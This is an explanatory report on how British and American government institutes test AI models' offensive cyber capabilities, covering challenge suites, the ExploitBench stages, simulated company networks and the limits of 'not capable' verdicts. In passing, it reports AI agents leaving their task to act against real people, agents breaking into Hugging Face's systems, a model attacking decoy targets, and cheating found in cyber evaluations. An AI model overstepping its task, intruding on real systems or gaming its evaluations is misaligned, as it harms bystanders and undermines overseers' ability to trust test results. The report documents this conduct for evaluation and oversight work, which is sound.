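# How government evaluators judge whether an AI model meaningfully helps cyber attackers, and why "not capable enough" is hard to establish

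## Who the evaluators are and what they are asked to decide

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, and often again afterwards, government specialists test how well it can carry out or assist cyberattacks. Officials use the results to decide whether the model would make attackers meaningfully more dangerous than they already are. If so, they may press the developer for stronger safeguards or warn the people who defend important networks. Concluding that it would not is harder to justify, because a model can fail a test either because it lacks the skill or because the testers did not bring that skill out.

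### The British and American institutes

In Britain, the evaluator is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it began testing in November 2023 and studied more than 30 leading systems over the next two years.

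AISI's technical partner on cyber is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on defending the country's networks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists NCSC staff among the experts who work closely with AISI. NCSC staff also helped AISI after an accident in the summer of 2026, when AI systems with internet access went outside their task during a cyber test and took sustained action against real people. AISI tightened its control of internet access, began to monitor runs in real time, and paused its highest-risk cyber tests for some weeks, which left the British government without the tests most relevant to the most dangerous models. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

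The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) appeared, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its evaluations from 2025 and the summer of 2026 use the name CAISI.

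CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The White House framework for testing models' hacking ability is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

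CAISI is asked to assess more than whether a model is dangerous. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, lists assessing foreign AI adoption and the state of international competition among CAISI's tasks. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the Commerce Secretary welcomed the result as proof that "American AI dominates." A wide gap is good news for American industry, but it does not by itself show whether the weaker model is dangerous.

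The center is small, and its position has become uncertain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the time, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports on how AI systems perform, which prompted questions from members of Congress. Two former officials told the AP that the White House wanted staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect that being closer to the president would bring it more money. The center still issues guidance on method, but no new American results on particular models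 have been made public since the summer, while AISI continued publishing into December.

### Capability, uplift and harm

Public discussion of a new model tends to conflate what the model can do, how much that helps a given attacker, and how much damage results. The evidence for each is different, and far more evidence exists about what models can do than about the other two.

To measure capability, evaluators usually run the model as an agent, building software around it that lets it use tools and take a series of steps towards a goal. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe this process in their technical report on OpenAI's o1 model. In each round, the software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, and the software carries it out on a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the result to the record.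 This repeats until the model succeeds or uses up its allowance, which evaluators set as a number of messages or of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Many of the tasks require an exploit, which is working code that turns a software flaw into control over a program or machine. The most severe result of an exploit is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. This was a central measure in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a Chinese model.

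A model may do much less for an ordinary customer than it is able to do, because developers add safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the model, while system-level safeguards are filters and monitors that the provider runs around it. In the Kimi K3 study, the two institutes tested closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, since a refusal would have hidden the skill they wanted to measure. The public versions have those safeguards on, so someone using the commercial product may get much less help than a high test score suggests.

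That reassurance does not apply to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. UK AISI notes that whoever runs the model decides whether to filter its use, that trained-in refusals are easy to remove, and that the developer cannot recall a copy to repair it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that such models have consistently trailed the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests. But evaluators still have to assume that an attacker can use all of an open-weight model's capabilities, and a mistaken verdict is hard to reverse once the files are public.

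Uplift is how much more an attacker can do, or how much faster or more cheaply, with the model than without it. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not, so testing the model alone is not enough. AISI has published such a comparison in biology. It asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols, and those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

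Measured uplift depends heavily on the comparison group. Had AISI's second group used the previous year's free chatbot instead of the internet alone, the figure would presumably have been lower. That lower figure would be marginal uplift, which is uplift measured against the tools and models attackers already have. Marginal uplift is usually the relevant measure for a release decision, because attackers keep their existing tools whatever officials decide. FedScoop defines uplift less carefully, as assistance beyond the user's existing knowledge, which leaves out the search engines and older models the user could already use. The method is still unsettled in government too, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

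Uplift also depends on who the attacker is, so a single score cannot describe it for every attacker. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, and "apprentice" tasks need less than a year. A model at that level might let a novice do things they couldn't do before, but it would add little for a competent criminal group and almost nothing for a state intelligence service, whose staff are far more skilled than an apprentice. A model that performs like an expert but needs skilled direction could well help the professionals more than the novice, because they would know what to ask of it.

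Harm is even further removed from a model's capabilities, because it also depends on whom attackers target, how quickly the targets fix their systems, and whether defenders have the same tools. A model that finds software flaws can help both an intruder and a company that wants to fix its product before release. US AISI and UK AISI observe that the balance between attackers and defenders shifts and depends partly on factors outside the models.

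Officials who must act on evaluations would find it convenient to have a threshold, a stated level of capability that triggers a response such as stronger safeguards or a government review. An evaluator could then report a rule-out finding, which is a conclusion that a model lacks a given capability or falls below the threshold. AISI says it tests some systems against thresholds set by their developers in its chemistry and biology work. In their published cyber work, though, AISI and CAISI mostly report measurements and comparisons, rarely name a pass mark, and avoid calling a model safe. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), the UK institute's first technical post, declined to offer "any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'." The findings go to national security officials and to AI companies, which use them in deciding how to release a model. Most of the judgement about how to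 act on the published measurements takes place out of public view.

### The first results, in 2024

That first post, from May 2024, covered five models already in public use, which AISI identified only by colours. AISI tested their cyber skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must get past a security obstacle to find a hidden piece of text. A computer can easily mark these challenges because the text is either right or wrong. AISI used 83 public challenges written for high-school students and 12 for university students, and gave each model three attempts at each.

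The best models solved more than half of the high-school set. On the university set, they had some success at working out what a compiled program does but made no progress on the other kinds of problem. Models may have seen the solutions to public challenges in their training data, so UK AISI had experts write ten new challenges in private. The models did about as well on those, so memory is unlikely to explain the results. AISI concluded that publicly available models could manage simple challenges but struggled with university-level ones. It added that users might work with models in ways the testers had not foreseen.

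In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that this was the first time they had shared results from a joint exercise. They tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way that December. For the cyber tests, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, and the British institute used a set of 47, 32 of them private.

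| Model tested before release | US tests: all 40 challenges | UK tests: apprentice-level tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model 35%) | 36% (best comparison model 29%) |
| o1 | 45% (best comparison model 35%) | 46% (best comparison model 46%) |

On these figures, the upgraded Sonnet was somewhat ahead of the best existing model on the British tests and slightly behind it on the American ones, where it solved 13 challenges and the other model solved 14. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) express uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each of the 40 American challenges counts as solved or unsolved and the model solves about a third, the standard error is roughly seven percentage points. A difference of 2.5 points is too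 small to be meaningful given that error, and the institutes' summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, cautions that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error.

The results for o1 were also mixed. It outperformed the comparison models on the American challenges but only matched the best of them on the British apprentice-level tasks. On easier British tasks, at the level of a technically minded non-expert, it solved 79%, while the best comparison model solved 90%. The 45% in the table is the share of challenges that o1 solved at least once in ten attempts, which is a fair measure if an attacker can tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. Its average over single attempts was 35%.

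The results reported in 2024 did not suggest that either model had transformed what attackers could do, but the institutes did not rule it out. Both technical reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release, and say that judging the size and likelihood of a risk requires considering factors the tests did not cover. The institutes also thought their scores might be too low, because they had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, they had limited time with the models, and the early version of o1 had trouble using its tools. To supplement the scores, the American institute had specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, read the records of o1's attempts and comment on how realistic the challenges were.

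Models have since become much better at these tests. At the start of 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks; by late 2025 the average was 50%. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. UK AISI reported that by May 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were close to a perfect score on the longest tasks in its suite of short, self-contained challenges. The longest of those would take a human expert 12 hours. Tests like this can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) found the same problem across the field.

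UK AISI has responded with harder tests. On 1 December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports a test on a simulated company network. The network's design had been through a security review, and its builders had deliberately left no way in. Both OpenAI models found a route and completed the attack. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public versions would do for a customer.

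## Evidence from short tasks and exploit benchmarks

Most published evidence about what AI models can do in a cyberattack comes from narrow cyber tasks, which are short, self-contained tests of one security skill with answers a computer can check. They are fairly cheap to run, and evaluators can give the same tasks to every new model. Exploit benchmarks use a similar approach to test a harder skill, turning a known software flaw into working attack code. Government evaluators use both, and during 2026 the best models came close to the maximum scores on them.

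### How a narrow cyber task works

A narrow cyber task works like the capture-the-flag challenges that AISI used in 2024. The evaluators build a small target, such as a website or a compiled program, with a security weakness. They put it on an isolated virtual computer and hide a piece of text, called a flag, behind the weakness. Because the flag is hard to guess, a correct answer is good evidence that the model exploited the weakness, and the evaluators don't have to judge how convincing its explanation is.

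A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports scores averaged over five attempts per task for recent models and ten for older ones. Like the single-attempt average for o1, these scores measure how often a model succeeds, not whether it can succeed at least once.

Isolation protects the score as well as the outside world, since a model that can reach the computer holding the answers may take the flag without doing the security work. This became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents working on an exploit benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test that put decoy targets around ExploitGym's hardest tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its GPT-5.6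 Sol model, running without production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

An evaluator can't tell from a captured flag alone how the model got it, even if the model captured it honestly. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws, and a second AI model judges whether the model under test used the intended one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. An attacker could use any flaw that worked, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can exploit one particular kind of flaw also has to check which flaw it used.

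### AISI's task suite

AISI's suite had 95 narrow tasks when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and 96 by that summer. The tasks cover finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI built the advanced tasks with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.

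The suite has four difficulty levels. To compare new models with old ones, UK AISI uses a fixed subset of 70 tasks. The last column of this table shows how much a level's score changes if a model goes from always failing one task to always solving it.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks in the subset | Effect of one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 | 5.6 points |
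| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 | 4.0 points |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 12.5 points |

With only eight expert tasks, a model gains an eighth of the marks if its training happened to cover the trick behind one of them. AISI did check one comparison based on the subset, between open-weight and closed models. On the full suite, with a much larger token budget, the closest matches stayed the same.

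The years of experience are a rough guide. UK AISI described apprentice-level work as needing less than a year of experience in its December 2025 trends report, but gave a range of one to three years in its 2026 account of the subset. An official told that a model has reached "apprentice level" could therefore picture a beginner or someone with a couple of years in the job.

The suite's best-known results are the expert-level scores that AISI published with its GPT-5.5 evaluation. They come from the larger suite, so they cover more than eight tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average success rates as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

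The gap between the top two is within the margin of error, as The Decoder notes. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts, five at each of 21 expert tasks. If that count is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73%, so its own score has changed by more than the gap between the two models.

These two models lead GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 by a much larger margin, 16 to 23 points, but the small number of tasks makes that margin uncertain. If a model solves most tasks either every time or never, five attempts at a task give little more information than one. On 21 tasks, the standard error of each score would then be about ten points, and the standard error of a difference between two scores about fifteen. The uncertainty would be smaller if success varied from attempt to attempt, or if evaluators compared the models task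 by task. The expert scores alone are weak evidence of a jump in capability, but the jump is probably real, since both leading models also completed a simulated network attack that earlier models had not.

The easier levels can't separate the strongest models, so almost everything the suite can still show about those models comes from its hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks, and leading models have solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. All four levels are still informative for a weaker model, such as a new open-weight release.

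### CAISI's public set of challenges

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a larger set of short tasks, CTF-Archive, which the American institute built from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge changes the score by about a third of a percentage point, and the standard error is about three points, so CTF-Archive can detect smaller differences between models than AISI's expert tasks can.

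The challenges come from an archive at pwn.college, a teaching platform run by Arizona State University. The platform's *CTF Archive* page describes it as an open-source collection of challenges from past competitions. *CTF Archive* (2025), a paper on the platform, says the collection spans more than a decade and is meant to let students practise on old challenges without rebuilding them.

The archive's challenges are free to download and are marked automatically, which is good for students but makes the archive risky as a test of AI. Models may already have seen the solutions, as with the public challenges of 2024, and a developer could also train a model on the challenges directly. AISI reduces this risk by withholding the details of its high-risk tasks, which it does mainly to prevent misuse. But this means outsiders can't check whether AISI's private tasks are realistic, or whether a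 few of them are broken.

### ExploitBench and its ladder

A capture-the-flag task usually ends in success or failure. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that such a result hides too much when the task is to write an exploit, because an exploit is built in stages that need different skills. Their benchmark records how far through these stages a model gets.

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages in Chrome and other browsers. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can while V8's normal defences are on, but it doesn't have to discover the flaw itself. The most important defence is a sandbox, which isolates the memory that a web page's code can use, so that a flaw there doesn't give an attacker access to the rest of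 the program.

The benchmark has 16 capability flags in five tiers. Here a flag is a stage the model has demonstrated, rather than a hidden piece of text. The table covers four of the nine models in the study and shows, for each kind of flag, the number of flaws out of 41 on which each model captured at least one. Each model had three attempts of up to 300 turns per flaw, and its best results count.

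| What the model demonstrated | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Gained some control over memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Read, changed or located memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
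| Achieved arbitrary code execution | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test that counted only arbitrary code execution would give GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5 all zero, even though Haiku could rarely trigger a flaw and GPT-5.5 had got past the sandbox twice. Many older benchmarks count triggering the flaw as a pass. On that measure, GPT-5.5 would look about three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview, even though only Mythos Preview could regularly achieve arbitrary code execution.

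The difference matters to an evaluator who wants to report that a model lacks a dangerous capability. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 captured every flag except the last, so it scored zero for completing the exploit. That score was accurate for the first set-up, but the model completed the exploit after a modest change, when Lee and Brumley replaced their own simple software with OpenAI's Codex coding tool. The ladder had already shown that GPT-5.5 was close, whereas nothing in Haiku's results suggested that Haiku was.

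A program does the scoring, with no AI judge. For the lower tiers, it runs the model's code on both the flawed and the repaired versions of V8 and compares the results. For the higher tiers, it sets challenges with random values and repeats them three times with memory rearranged. This catches code that relies on a fixed memory address staying correct. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained such addresses, and none earned credit for them.

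Evaluators can still lose much of this detail when they summarise it, because very different models can get similar scores. CAISI reports the percentage of all available flags that a model captures, and the public leaderboard averages flags in a similar way, as Epoch AI, a research group, explains. Each flag counts equally, so if all 16 flags apply to every flaw, a model that captured every flag up to the edge of the sandbox and none beyond it would score 56% (nine of the 16). Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's test, yet it took full control on 18 flaws in the original study.

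### The July 2026 scores

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July 2026. It gave these results for cyber capability, with standard errors:

| Model | ExploitBench (flags captured) | CTF-Archive (challenges solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
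| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not available | 32% (estimated from part of the set) |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, though the gap is too small to be sure of, while Mythos Preview scores far higher on ExploitBench. The two models also scored about the same on AISI's expert tasks. Epoch AI argues that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, and that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the models didn't show this because scores were already too close to the maximum. An evaluator who had only short tasks could have concluded that the two models posed about the same risk.

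The small errors on the ExploitBench scores are about the size one would get by treating each flag on each of three attempts as a separate trial, which would make nearly 2,000 trials per model. But a model tends to capture flags on the same flaw together, because it can rarely capture the later ones without the earlier ones. The 41 flaws are also a small sample of those an attacker might use, so the uncertainty about how a model would do on others is probably larger than one point.

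Differences in set-up can also matter more than the stated error. The Decoder reported leaderboard averages from May of 9.90 flags out of 16 (62%) for Mythos Preview and 5.51 (34%) for GPT-5.5. CAISI used its own version of the benchmark and also found Mythos Preview ahead, but by 17 percentage points rather than the leaderboard's 27.

On 1 September, less than eight weeks after CAISI's report, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. It does not define the percentage, so those two figures may not be directly comparable with CAISI's. The perfect score does mean that the benchmark can't measure how much stronger any later model is. ExploitBench had been a good test of the strongest models for only about four months, though it can still compare weaker ones,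 and the two institutes used it on Kimi K3.

### When the test is in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or material close to them, were in a model's training data. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and so are write-ups of how to exploit some of them.

Lee and Brumley found that models seemed to recall general techniques, much as a human researcher would, rather than copy whole exploits. An exploit copied with its old memory addresses would fail on the random challenges, but a model could still remember the method and rebuild the exploit, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorization. They did find strong evidence against it in one case, where Mythos Preview carried out an exploit plan that Lee had discussed privately with another specialist and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no public information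 existed on that technique.

To address the concern about memorization, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, compared with 100% on the original. The difference can't all be attributed to memory, because the tests differ in other ways. The new one counts only arbitrary code execution, which some of its flaws may not allow, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have remembered.

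The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful, since both models were tested on the same new flaws. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on its work. The gap between the two models is much wider on the new flaws than on the old benchmark, at least in relative terms. Astra's advantage was real, and the old benchmark understated how large it was on unfamiliar flaws.

CAISI's results show why a private test is useful. Z.ai cited standard benchmarks to place GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on a private software engineering benchmark that CAISI calls uncontaminated, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Both cyber capability tests in the same report are public, so they can't provide this kind of check.

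Contamination usually raises a score, so a model that fails a public benchmark despite possibly having seen the answers is probably weak at that kind of task. This makes a low score somewhat better evidence that a model is not dangerous than it first appears. Contamination is a bigger problem when comparing models, because a newer model is more likely to have been trained on descriptions of a given flaw and may match an older model's score without being as skilled.

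### What these tests leave out

An attacker has to choose whom to attack, discover what systems they run and work out which of those systems might be vulnerable. In a narrow task, the evaluators have already done this. They give the model a target, which is itself a strong hint that the target contains a weakness. ExploitBench goes further by supplying the flaw and its fix. This resembles the period between a company publishing a fix and all its users installing it, when attackers can study the fix too. ExploitBench results are weak evidence of whether a model can find new flaws. OpenAI judged that ability in GPT-6 Astra partly by having experts test the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

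The tests also don't require a model to stay undetected. A model can submit as many failed exploits to ExploitBench as its 300 turns allow, without penalty. In a real break-in, a failed attempt may crash the target and alert its owner, and Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers sometimes get only one try. ExploitBench does require an exploit to work in three successive rounds, but always on a version of V8 that the model knows. Lee and Brumley leave out the work of making an exploit reliable when the target's version is uncertain, getting it past security software and keeping access afterwards. They warn against reading their scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

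These omissions make a high score less alarming, but a low score still doesn't show that a model is safe. The suite covers only some of the skills that matter in real attacks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so a model could do badly on it and still help an attacker, for instance by sorting through stolen documents or writing a message that persuades an employee to open a file.

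The tests also examine skills one at a time. A real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across several computers, and the attacker has to remember which passwords worked, notice when a route is blocked and try another. A model could solve every narrow task and still fail to complete a long operation. It could also fail several of the tasks but get through a network that had an easier way in. Evaluators have to give models a whole network to attack to see how they handle a full intrusion.

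## Evidence from simulated company networks

Evaluators call a simulated company network a cyber range. Its simulated computers are connected roughly as a company's would be, and a model has to carry an attack from one computer to the next until it reaches a goal such as a protected database. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that AISI began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

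### What linked steps add

A range requires a model to plan and keep track of what it has learned, and it also makes reliability much more important than in a short task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, which would be an excellent score on a set of short tasks. If a single failure ended the attack, the model would complete it only about 3% of the time (0.9^32). If the model instead noticed each failure and got one more try with the same odds, it would get past each step 99% of the time and complete the whole attack about 72% of the time.

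These figures are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a second try often fails for the same reason as the first. But two models with the same score on short tasks could perform very differently on a range if one is better at recovering from its mistakes.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

UK AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network). The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between computers and do some reverse engineering. The paper also describes how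 the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, which evaluators use to track a model's progress.

The model works in the same kind of loop that the institutes used in 2024, with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that includes standard security-testing tools. Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, forty times the 2.5 million that AISI allows per attempt when it compares old and new models on short tasks. Over a run that long, the software has to condense older parts of the record so that the model can keep working from it.

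AISI deliberately made this network easy to attack. The builders planted a chain of weaknesses, and the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside. No security staff try to stop it, and the network lacks the defensive tools a well-protected company would run. The model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

Cooling Tower is the counterpart for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It also includes some ordinary IT systems, which affected the first results.

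### Which models completed them

No model had completed either range before April 2026, when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A second version of the model did better within weeks. The table shows how many attacks each of the leading closed models completed that spring.

| Model | Results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | not completed |
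| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 (first reported as 2 of 10) | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's first result, covered by Digital Watch, made it the second model to complete The Last Ones. The higher figure comes from AISI's account in May. TechInformed reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded one time in ten that summer.

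The first version of Mythos Preview looks less far ahead when measured by the average number of steps completed, which AISI reports as 22, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The three complete attacks account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for the seven failed attempts. Those failed attempts therefore got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6 did, and most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete attacks.

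Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Together, the two versions of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally capable, the newer version would still lead by at least the observed margin almost one time in five by chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this makes the improvement more credible.

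The same problem affects a score of zero, which matters more to an evaluator who wants to report that a model lacks a capability. A model that completes a range one time in four will fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time. An attacker who can make a few dozen attempts would probably discover the capability that the evaluator missed.

A verdict can also go out of date without the developer releasing anything new. In April, AISI could accurately report that Mythos Preview had not completed Cooling Tower. A month later, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), also called Mythos Preview, had completed it. AISI notes that such checkpoints can change its estimate of what the best models can do.

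### What it means when an attack stalls

Most range attempts in the spring of 2026 ended partway through, so evaluators often have to judge a model by how far it got. UK AISI warns that the step count doesn't show why a model stalled. The model may lack the security skill that the next step requires, or it may have the skill but be unable to stay on track during a long task.

The reason a model fails matters when judging how dangerous it is. If the model lacks a skill, it will probably fail at that kind of step on other networks too. If it loses track of a long job, better software around it might fix the problem, or a person could check in occasionally and remind it what it was doing. The range measures what a model can do alone, but few real attackers would require it to work alone. A criminal who knew how to get past the difficult step could do it by hand and then let the model continue.

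The steps on a range form a chain, so a model that stalls at step 11 also gives no evidence of its ability on the other 21. The clearest case is the first version of Mythos Preview, which got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower. AISI said that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An official who read only that a leading model had failed the industrial range could easily have concluded that the model was bad at such attacks.

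Partly completed attacks are also hard to interpret. The steps vary in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of 32 may have done much more or much less than half of the expert's 20 hours of work. An intruder can also do damage without reaching the last step. Someone who has stolen a few employees' passwords can sell them or use them for fraud without finding the database. Evaluators might reasonably treat some of the nine milestones as worrying in themselves.

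Evaluators could resolve some of this uncertainty by reading the full record of each attempt and reporting why it stopped. They need to read the records of successful attempts too, because UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI expected Mythos Preview to get further if given more than 100 million tokens, so some attempts may have stopped only because they ran out of tokens.

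### Zero Energy

By the spring, AISI could see that undefended networks would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, so it built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

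Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and they follow many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. Also unlike The Last Ones, it has no attack path planted by its builders. UK AISI says the range is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a path on its own. This design also removes most of the concern about memorised answers, because there was no intended solution to leak into a model's training data.

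AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs below are medians, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
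| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

These results are much less ambiguous than those from the spring. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably more reliable than that on this network. It also took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about two-fifths as much. Since both models succeeded every time, time and cost are the only published measures that still distinguish them on Zero Energy.

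AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, none of which it had seen on its ranges before. Toolmaking matters for uplift because a model that can only run existing tools saves an attacker time, whereas one that can make new tools may let the attacker do things they couldn't do before.

AISI spent five months building a range that the strongest models completed the first time they tried. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. Evaluators depend on forecasts like this one to judge how close models are to becoming dangerous, and here some of the best-informed people in government were wrong about a test they had designed. The range should still be useful for testing weaker models and those of other companies, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) lists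 as a next step.

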